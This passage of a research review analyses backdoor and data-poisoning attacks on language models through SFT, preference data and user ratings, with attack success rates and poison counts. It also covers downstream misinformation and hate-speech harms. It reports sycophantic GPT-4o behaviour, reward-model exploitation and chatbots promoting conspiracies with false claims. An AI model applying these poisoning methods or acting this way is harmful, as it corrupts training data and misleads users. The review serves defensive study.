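Sanderson and colleagues ran both PPO and DPO on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also studied what happens to a backdoor planted in an earlier training stage. They poisoned randomly chosen examples from the refusals in the SFT data, the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, or both, then counted how often the finished model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger.

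Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave a success rate of over 90% immediately after SFT. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then brought the rate close to zero on every model. A developer who tested only the finished chatbot would conclude that the SFT poison had been harmless.

Poisoned preference data gave a very different result under DPO. The table shows the outcomes for Qwen3 1.7B. The counts are approximate and assume that Sanderson and colleagues used all 42,537 pairs.

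| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | Total poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | 0% | 180 | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% (851) | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% (23) | 1% (425) | 448 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 303 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the percentages from the two datasets together. By that measure, the attacks in the second and fourth rows both use 1.5% poison, and the one in the last row uses 2.5% for a worse result. But one percent of the refusals is 45 examples, while one percent of the pairs is about 425. Counted in examples, splitting the poison between the stages is even more efficient than they report, and the last row uses the fewest poisoned examples of the attacks that worked at all. Which count matters depends on the attacker, who may find it much easier to get into one dataset than the other.

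Under PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself. When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned 2% of the refusals in the SFT data, the attack's success rose sharply on the larger models. Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even when they poisoned 10% of the reward model's data. On Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals was enough for the corrupted reward model to make triggered answers clearly more harmful.

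This fits the explanation of why PPO needs so much poisoned data. The SFT examples teach the chatbot to produce harmful answers when the trigger is present, and the corrupted reward model then rewards them. It also casts some doubt on Rando and Tramèr's threshold of 5%. In their experiments the poisoned pairs were also in the SFT data, so the chatbot had trained on harmful answers before PPO began. They state that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but Sanderson and colleagues' failure at the same poison rate suggests that it doesn't always, although they used different models and settings.

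Sanderson and colleagues' experiments allow a better comparison of PPO and DPO than results from separate papers would, but the training settings differed. With DPO, the researchers updated all of the model's weights and set β to 0.1. With PPO, they set β to 0.3 and used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. The two values of β are not directly comparable, because the scale of a reward model's scores affects how strongly the penalty acts. Still, the PPO settings may account for some of its apparent resistance.

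Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training only "deactivates" an SFT backdoor. But in most of their combined attacks, the poisoned preference data came directly after SFT, with no clean training in between to deactivate the backdoor. When they put a clean DPO stage between poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model, on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the backdoor mostly did not return, which looks more like removal than deactivation. A backdoor planted in the DPO data did last through PPO, but the reward model in that test was also poisoned, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would survive clean PPO.

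Two attackers working independently would be unlikely to achieve these combined effects, because both stages have to use the same trigger. Sanderson and colleagues tried a different trigger at each stage on Llama-3 8B, poisoning 1% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs. A clean reward model gave the answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers at once was about as harmful as using the DPO trigger alone.

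### Ranking an answer and producing it

Poisoned DPO data had a much weaker effect in the BenchDoor study by Wu and colleagues, where the trigger was the topic of AI. Even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, only 30% of Pythia-2.8B's answers and 7% of Qwen2.5-7B's gave the attacker's negative opinion.

Both models had learned the preferences in the poisoned pairs. Before DPO, Pythia gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5% of the poisoned training pairs, and Qwen did so in 1.3%. After DPO, the figures were 98.7% for Pythia and 99.6% for Qwen.

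A chatbot can learn to rank a poisoned answer above the rejected alternative and still rarely write it, because ranking compares the probabilities of two fixed texts, while the chatbot draws its answer from everything it could write. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are of the poisoned kind, 20% resemble the rejected alternative and 79% are something else. After DPO, the shares might be 2%, 0.5% and 97.5%. The poisoned kind has gone from one-twentieth as likely as the alternative to four times as likely. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss on a pair with these probabilities falls from 0.69 to 0.50, so training appears to be working, even though users would see the poisoned behaviour in only one answer in 50.

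DPO can even make the preferred answer less likely, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds the same effect on test data and links it to similarity between the two answers in a pair. The labels don't determine which other answers gain the lost probability. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO provides no preference signal about an answer that appears in none of the pairs.

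In the BenchDoor pairs, the rejected answer gave much the same information as the preferred one without the negative opinion, so conditions favoured displacement. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's focus on relative preference may explain the weak attack, but they report only which answer was more probable, not whether either answer's probability fell. They also measured the ranking on training pairs but the behaviour on new prompts, so part of the gap between the two may be an ordinary failure to generalise.

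The difference between the behaviours could explain much of the conflict with the findings of Sanderson and colleagues. A chatbot mainly either refuses a harmful request or complies with it, so labels that make refusal less likely shift much of that probability to answers that comply. But a question about AI has many neutral answers, and making one less likely may just make the others more common.

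The experiments differ in other ways too:

| | Sanderson and colleagues | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Wu and colleagues (BenchDoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained with DPO | Llama-3 8B and Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA | LoRA |
| Passes through the data | One | Two to five | One |
| Trigger | Fixed phrase | Fixed text | A subject |
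| Behaviour | Complying with harmful requests | Complying with harmful requests | Giving an unrequested negative opinion |
| Measure of success | Inspection of answers | Scores from GPT-4 and a clean reward model | Share of answers with the opinion |

A subject is harder to define than a phrase, and Fu and colleagues found in PoisonBench that changing only the trigger could turn an attack that almost always failed into one that almost always succeeded. But the same subject worked as a trigger in another BenchDoor experiment, where Wu and colleagues used SFT on multiple-choice questions with a poison rate of 5% and the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time. So models can learn to react to the subject, at least when SFT directly raises the probability of a short answer.

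LoRA can't be the whole explanation, since Pathmanathan and colleagues used it and still produced strong backdoors, though with more passes through the data. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the difference between 30% and 7% may partly be chance.

### Backdoors from other training data

Clean preference training probably works best against behaviour that its pairs directly oppose. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and the clean pairs that suppressed it rewarded less harmful answers to such requests. Evidence from backdoors planted in other training data fits this idea, but those experiments did not test how much poisoned preference data an attacker would need.

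Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they pretrained three small Qwen3 models, so that a trigger would make the models run a command of the attacker's choosing. They then trained each model to operate a computer by typing commands. All the later training was clean and included DPO on safety preferences from HH-RLHF. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning (GRPO).

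These rates can't be compared directly with those in the chatbot experiments, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the attacker's command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% result. The other kind of trigger reached only 10.5%, and smaller models were less vulnerable to both. Even so, the backdoor showed no change during DPO. Preferences about harmful conversation contain little evidence about which commands to run, so training on them did little to remove it.

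Ordinary tests also failed to detect this poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the attacker's command, and after pretraining they scored within a point of the clean models on benchmarks.

Jailbreaks also appear to be easier to remove than other backdoors planted during pretraining. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four aims. Attacks that made a model useless, changed its beliefs or made it reveal its prompt measurably survived SFT and DPO, but the jailbreak did not persist as strongly.

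Clean preference pairs on an unsuitable subject may only partly remove a backdoor, and may also make the model perform worse. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked reasoning used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then applied DPO with 10,000 clean pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics. The attack succeeded less often afterwards, but still more than half the time, and the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks fell.

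## Poisoning through ordinary user feedback

Most of the attacks described so far need access that few people have. An ordinary user can only send a chatbot messages and rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But if the provider trains on those ratings, they help shape the chatbot that everyone else uses.

The main obstacle for an attacker is that users can only rate the chatbot's answers, not write them. Suppose someone wants a chatbot to tell people that a healthy company has gone bankrupt. They can't add that sentence to the training data, and the chatbot would not normally write it for them to rate.

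### Getting the model to write the falsehood

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), an MIT study, describes how an attacker can poison a model using only prompts and ratings. The attacker sends a request that leads the model to give either a true statement or a false one, more or less at random, then presses thumbs-up if the statement is false and thumbs-down if it is true. Other users don't see these exchanges, but the provider's logs now contain a false answer that its own model wrote and a user apparently liked. Training on it makes the model more likely to write that answer again, and the attacker hopes the model will also give it to people who ask an ordinary question about the subject.

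The effect of a rating depends on how often the model already gives the false statement. If it never does, there is nothing to reward, and if it always does, the statement's probability can't rise. In a simplified case with two possible answers, the average effect of rating one reply is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the false statement. The effect is largest when p is 50% and about a fifth as large when p is 5%.

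Language models complied fairly often. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of its replies, Qwen2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023, in 68%. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its figure covers only this first step.

Hillel and colleagues report their main training results for Zephyr-7B, using simulated ratings rather than ratings from a live product. They built the logs that such an attacker would leave and mixed them with ordinary preference data from UltraFeedback. They trained the model mostly with KTO, which can learn from single ratings. The standard set-up used 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

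### Choosing a false claim and volunteering it

Hillel and colleagues tested the trained models in two ways. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a true statement and a false one. In the open-ended tests, it answered a plain question, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the attacker's claim. The table gives results for the standard set-up.

| What the attacker promoted | Training method | Test | Before the attack | After the attack |
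|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal, basic requests | KTO | Multiple choice | 5% | 51% |
| The same, with the target question added to each request | KTO | Multiple choice | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | KTO | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| Code that skips a security check | KTO | Multiple choice | – | 53% |
| Code that skips a security check | KTO | Open-ended | – | 60% |
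| False claim about an invented animal | DPO | Multiple choice | 5% | 11% |
| False claim about an invented animal | DPO | Open-ended | – | 5% |

The attack increased how often the model chose the false financial news by 47 percentage points, compared with 60 for the invented animal. The financial result looks strongest partly because the model already chose the false news 34% of the time before the attack. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to small models' tendency to make things up when a financial question is ambiguous.

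The false facts mostly did not appear in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, and the model kept answering as before. The false claims appeared in 16% of answers only when they used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them. An attacker would then have to supply 5,000 ratings, as many as all other users combined.

Part of this gap may arise because the two tests examined models trained with different settings. For the open-ended tests, Hillel and colleagues used one-fifth the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, to stop KTO from making the model collapse.

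KTO can teach a model to volunteer a falsehood. Hillel and colleagues gave the attacker direct access to the data, which then included plain questions with false answers marked as good. At the same 10% poison rate, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. The weak point of the user's attack must therefore be that training on the attacker's odd requests carries over poorly to ordinary questions.

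The multiple-choice tests make that step look easier than it is. A multiple-choice question, like the attacker's requests, contains both statements, so the model only has to pick one. Someone who simply asks about the animal supplies neither, and the model has to produce the claim unaided. The odd wording of the attacker's requests may also act as an accidental trigger, so that the model gives the false answer to similar requests and to few others. In the BenchDoor tests of DPO, Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between ranking a poisoned answer first and writing it.

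Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model's existing behaviour more likely than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training. If so, providers that train on ratings should worry more about harmful behaviours than about invented facts. Ordinary capability tests may not reveal the attacks, since scores on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge benchmark, barely changed after them.

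The effect under DPO was small, at 11% compared with 65% under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two effects "comparable". They don't make clear whether the 11% is the rate at which the model chose the false claim or the increase in that rate, but it is far below the KTO figure either way. They kept the DPO settings as close as possible to those for KTO, so an attack designed for DPO might do better.

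These results support a much narrower claim than the statement in the study's abstract that "a single unprivileged user can induce persistent, system-wide changes to model behavior". In a simulation, 200 ratings changed which of two statements a small model picked and made it write less secure code. There is little evidence that one user could make a chatbot volunteer a false fact. The experiments also do not establish that the changes persist, because each ends after one training run, whereas a provider that learns from ratings would keep training on new ones.

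The claim that a single user could carry out the attack is also doubtful. One person can easily send 200 messages, but no one person supplies 10% of the ratings for a popular chatbot. The attack is a realistic threat to a large provider only if its success depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned ratings, rather than their share of the total.

### Number or share

Hillel and colleagues tested this with the false financial news, again using multiple choice. A hundred poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the dataset also contained 10,000 ordinary examples, so that 1% of it was poisoned, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If that holds in general, a chatbot doesn't become safer as more people rate its answers.

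The best-known evidence for this idea comes from other kinds of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents meant to teach them to write gibberish after a trigger. 250 documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

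They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. Their poisoned examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, reaching a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker has to add four examples when the dataset becomes a hundred times larger.

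The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how the developer trains the model. Souly and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a trigger that made the model answer in German. They needed 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate at the lowest learning rate, and 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

The result may not carry over to ratings. None of these experiments used preference data and, more fundamentally, all of the attacks used a trigger, so the extra honest data contained nothing to counteract them.

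The make-up of the clean data matters too. In the Llama experiments, only the number of harmless instructions increased a hundredfold. The number of clean examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned ones. The experiments therefore show that adding harmless instructions doesn't dilute a backdoor, but they didn't test the effect of adding more refusal examples.

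Hillel and colleagues used no trigger, but their clean data, from UltraFeedback, was just as unrelated to the attack. They suggest that ordinary feedback fails to cancel the attack because it changes the model in unrelated ways. Users of a real chatbot, however, do ask about the stock market and rate the answers, and the number of those ratings grows as the product grows.

A vote count like the one for flipped labels gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose one rating in 10,000 concerns the attacker's subject, and 90% of those favour the true answer. A million ratings would then include 100 on the subject, 90 for the true answer and 10 against it, so the attacker would need to add 81 to win a majority. With 100 million ratings, the attacker would need to add 8,001. The number needed stays constant as the dataset grows only if honest users don't rate answers on the subject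 at all, for example because it is an animal the attacker made up.

Another result from Souly and colleagues supports the idea that relevance matters more than volume. After planting the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, they trained the model on questions in German with answers in English, the opposite of the planted habit. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Because this training came after the poisoning instead of alongside it, the result is not exactly comparable with the earlier experiments. The procedure does resemble a provider continually updating a chatbot on new feedback, and the result suggests that a planted claim might fade once enough people rate correct answers about it.

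Research on preference data hasn't settled whether a poison's effect depends on the share of poisoned pairs or on their number. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the pairs before their backdoor appeared in a chatbot after PPO. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case in which clean data weakens a poison. But Rando and Tramèr used one dataset of fixed size, so lowering the share also lowered the number, and their threshold could reflect either.

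Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

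Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave it unclear what the trait belongs to, because the task and the name always appear together. Training then ties the trait to the task, which ordinary conversations don't contain. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, so they shift the association to the name. In their simplified statistical model, the share of the trait that passes to the copy is

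L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean lists raises L to 76%, while adding any amount of unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The effect also disappeared in the experiment when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

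This effect was shown with supervised fine-tuning, and it is unknown whether ratings can produce it too. If they can, a provider that tested a suspicious account's ratings by training a model on them alone might find nothing wrong, even though the same ratings would plant a backdoor when mixed with other users' ratings.

### Harm from ratings without an attacker

OpenAI has given the clearest public account of ratings going wrong in a major product, and no attacker was involved. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night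 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

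OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its rewards, but a hypothetical example shows how adding a new reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main reward, while the flattering answer wins by 1.5 points on the reward from user ratings. If the ratings make up 30% of the total weight, the candid answer still wins, with a weighted advantage of 0.7 against 0.45. If they make up more than 40%, the flattering answer wins, even though neither reward model has changed.

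OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly checking the update with the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well on that check.

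The episode is weak evidence about attackers. OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much of the harm came from ratings. The ratings also came from a huge number of people who liked agreeable answers, and a saboteur with a few hundred ratings would have far less influence. The episode does show that in 2025 user ratings fed into the reward for the world's most popular chatbot, and that a change in tone obvious to the public within days could pass the company's tests. A false claim about one company or medicine would be much harder to spot than a change in tone.

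User feedback can also reward harmful answers when nobody intends to corrupt the model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback that people write in their messages, such as praise or complaints, instead of giving it through buttons. In two large collections of real conversations, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Reading examples, the researchers found that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. In the Chatbot Arena collection, many of the praised answers responded to attempts to get around the model's safety training.

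These users presumably wanted the answer and didn't care what the model learned. But a provider that trained on their praise would teach the chatbot to comply with harmful requests, much as a poisoner's flipped labels do. It would also introduce errors, because software has to identify the feedback first and can misclassify it. When GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues used for this, had to label every turn of a conversation as praise, complaint or neither, it was right only 55% of the time.

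### What providers do with ratings

Meta's account of its AI characters is more detailed than OpenAI's about why ratings are hard to use. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user reactions: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji, written feedback, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because a chatbot could raise its score without giving better answers.

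Nie and colleagues give four reasons, all of which come from honest behaviour. Users often ignore a helpful clarifying question and save the thumbs-up for the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, among thanks and goodbyes, which rewards flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to what happened at OpenAI. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of good and bad ratings, so a model can predict the rating from the kind of conversation and ignore the quality of the answer. The predictions also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier messages.

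A failed update made Nie and colleagues more cautious. Their reward model for user conversations scored the twelfth version of the chatbot above the previous one 70.7% of the time, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in a live trial. They concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model, and they now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning.

Meta still makes some use of ratings. Its version of best-of-N ranks candidate answers partly by predicting whether the user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will continue the conversation. An attacker's rating would therefore have only an indirect effect. It would have to change the model that predicts thumbs-ups so that the model favoured the attacker's claim in answers to other people's prompts. Even then, the rating could promote the claim only if the chatbot had already written it in one of the candidates.

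When Meta selects user conversations for training, it removes prompts that closely resemble one another and limits each chatbot character to 3% of the total. These steps are meant to keep the data varied, but they should also reduce the effect of an attacker who sends hundreds of similar requests to one character. Meta's aim is engaging conversation, so its findings may not apply fully to chatbots that people consult for facts.

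OpenAI said after the 2025 episode that it would revise how it collects feedback and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Both OpenAI and Anthropic still list data from users among the possible sources for their 2026 models, but their descriptions of the training data don't show how much a rating counts. An attack like the one Hillel and colleagues simulated might work on a provider that trains directly on individual ratings, but would probably achieve little against one that uses them as Meta does. Outsiders, including attackers, can't tell which kind of provider they are dealing with.

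## Misinformation, hate speech and harmful health advice

Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, warned that poisoned chatbots could produce fake news, hate speech or dangerous health advice. For any of these harms to occur, the poisoned data must change what the chatbot says, the changed answers must reach people other than the attacker, and those people must believe them, act on them or suffer from them in some other way.

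Suppose 12,000 people a week ask a chatbot about a certain company, the poisoned model makes a false claim in a tenth of its answers, and half of the people who read the claim believe it. Multiplying these figures gives 600 people misled each week. Researchers have measured how poisoned preference data changes a model's answers, but they have measured whether people believe false claims mostly with chatbots told to mislead them. These were separate experiments on different models, so their results can't just be multiplied together.

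A backdoor whose trigger is a secret phrase can't mislead the public, because only people who know the phrase will see the bad answers. It can still serve someone who wants a chatbot to help with harmful requests. To harm other users, an attacker needs poisoning that works without a trigger, or a trigger that people use unknowingly, such as a politician's name, a subject or a dialect.

### Misinformation

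There is only weak evidence that ordinary users can make a chatbot spread misinformation by poisoning its preference data. In Hillel and colleagues' simulations, poisoned ratings taught a small model to pick false financial news from two options, but mostly failed to make it generate false facts on its own. Poisoning worked far better when the attacker had direct access to the training data. PoisonBench showed that attacks on preference data can also make answers less truthful in general, without inserting a particular false claim.

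If an attack succeeds, the altered model gives its falsehood to people when they ask, in private and in new words each time, and can answer their follow-up questions. By contrast, people have to find a false article, and because its text and address are fixed, a platform can remove it and a fact-checker can quote it once somebody notices it. Someone who poisons a model also does not need to publish anything, whereas the people behind one campaign described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* published more than half a million words in nine days on a fake think tank's website, in the hope of influencing chatbots.

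The model also already has an audience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so the 12,000 people in the example above would be one user in 100,000. However, a developer can stop the falsehood for everyone at once by replacing the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, while copies of an article may stay online for years.

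The third link has the best evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief after one conversation, and the share of the chatbot's checkable claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

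| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
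| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

Most of the chatbots raised some participants' belief in a theory about as much as they lowered others'. The false arguments did not seem to lower participants' opinion of the chatbot. In the first experiment, compared with people whose chatbot argued against the theory, those whose chatbot promoted it rated the chatbot as more informative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more.

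The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies as readily as a version with its safeguards removed. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 instead argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. This resistance protects against a user or company that instructs the model to mislead, whereas a poisoner gives no such instruction and corrupts the training that is supposed to make the model truthful.

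The experiments probably overstate what a poisoned model would do to its users' beliefs. Costello and colleagues' chatbots were instructed to persuade and made about a dozen relevant factual claims in each conversation, whereas a model that has learned one false sentence might state it only once. If the user asked for evidence, the rest of the model's knowledge might contradict the claim. Similarly, when the researchers told GPT-4o to promote theories using only accurate arguments, it sometimes started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

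Two studies suggest that chatbots persuade people by giving supporting evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories under several sets of instructions. Only an instruction to avoid evidence and reasoned argument clearly weakened the effect. Halving the length of the conversation or telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that political conversations shifted opinions by 9.4 percentage points on average and by an estimated 15.9 under the most persuasive conditions. Under those conditions, the chatbots made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of these claims were inaccurate. However, for a given total number of claims, chatbots that made more false ones were no more persuasive. A poisoner would therefore do best to teach a model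 a body of plausible evidence, which is much harder than teaching it one sentence.

Jones and colleagues' experiments are closer to everyday use because they tested how people respond to a chatbot after seeing how reliable it is. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they weren't told the correct answer, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, though the researchers found no real difference between the two.

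A poisoned chatbot would usually be right, since an attacker gains nothing by corrupting answers on subjects outside the attack's target. One part of the first experiment resembles that situation. Twenty-four participants had four conversations with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and each time they saw that it was correct. In the fifth conversation it argued for a false answer, and their confidence moved towards that answer by about 46 points on average. The fifth conversation was about the question each participant had been least sure of, so the effect should be smaller for firmly held beliefs, although people usually ask chatbots about things they don't know.

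Using chatbots regularly may not teach people to notice their errors. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an accurate chatbot made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it. In Costello and colleagues' data, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

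Experiments give good reason to doubt that false beliefs would last or spread. In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and had a second conversation correct the false claims. Belief then fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants were also reluctant to repeat what they had come to believe. When the researchers instructed Claude, Gemini or Grok to argue for a theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour rose by less than nine percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, the share fell by about 21 points. It fell by about 24 points when the researchers told the chatbots to argue against a theory.

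But the researchers knew exactly which claims were false and corrected them immediately. Someone misled by a poisoned chatbot gets no such correction, and may check the claim by asking the same chatbot again. The reluctance to post also matters less, because a chatbot with millions of users can spread a claim widely even if none of them share it. A falsehood about a company or a medicine may do harm even if the people who asked believe it for only a day.

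### Hate speech

No published test on preference data appears to have counted hateful answers before and after an attack. Entezami and Naseh came closest with their label-flipping platform. They tested the tuned GPT-2 models on prompts taken partly from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech, but measured only how a clean reward model scored the answers. A low score can mean that an answer is dull or confused rather than hateful. They write that a large human evaluation would be more reliable.

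Their method may also reward less hatred than it seems to. The hidden classifier selects any pair whose text contains hate speech, even if the rejected answer is no more hateful than the chosen one. If a user writes something racist and both answers object to it, flipping the label only rewards the weaker objection.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) helps to estimate how much flipping preference labels might increase toxicity. Its researchers had each model complete about 1,200 unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic text, five times each, and recorded the most toxic completion of each sentence. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell slightly after PPO or DPO, but none of the changes were statistically significant. The researchers attribute the fall to training that pushes the model away from rejected answers, which are usually more toxic than the preferred answers they are paired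 with. Flipped labels should therefore push the model towards more toxic answers, but if correct labels barely reduce toxicity, reversing some of them may barely raise it.

Counts of harmful answers offer indirect evidence about hate speech. In the RankPoison experiments, label flips meant to affect only answer length also made more answers harmful, and the less selective version of the attack nearly doubled the share of harmful answers. The moderation model that judged them looked for several kinds of harm, so it's unclear how many were hateful. PoisonBench is less relevant than reviews sometimes suggest. Its deterioration scores measure qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not hateful language, although Zhao and colleagues list harmlessness among the qualities it degraded.

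The most detailed study of poisoning and racism used SFT data. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a dialect could act as a trigger. They had ChatGPT write prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and answers that each expressed one of ten racist stereotypes. They mixed 4 to 200 of these examples with ordinary instructions from the public dataset Dolly-15k and trained small Llama models on the result. They compared the models' replies to AAVE prompts with replies to the same prompts in Standard American English.

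Unlike most backdoors, this design can harm the public, because speakers of a dialect supply the trigger whenever they write as they normally do. They would receive worse answers than other people without knowing why, and a developer who tested the model only in standard English might see nothing wrong.

The table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify, an automatic classifier, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100.

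| Approximate clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Llama 1B, AAVE | Llama 1B, standard | Llama 3B, AAVE | Llama 3B, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
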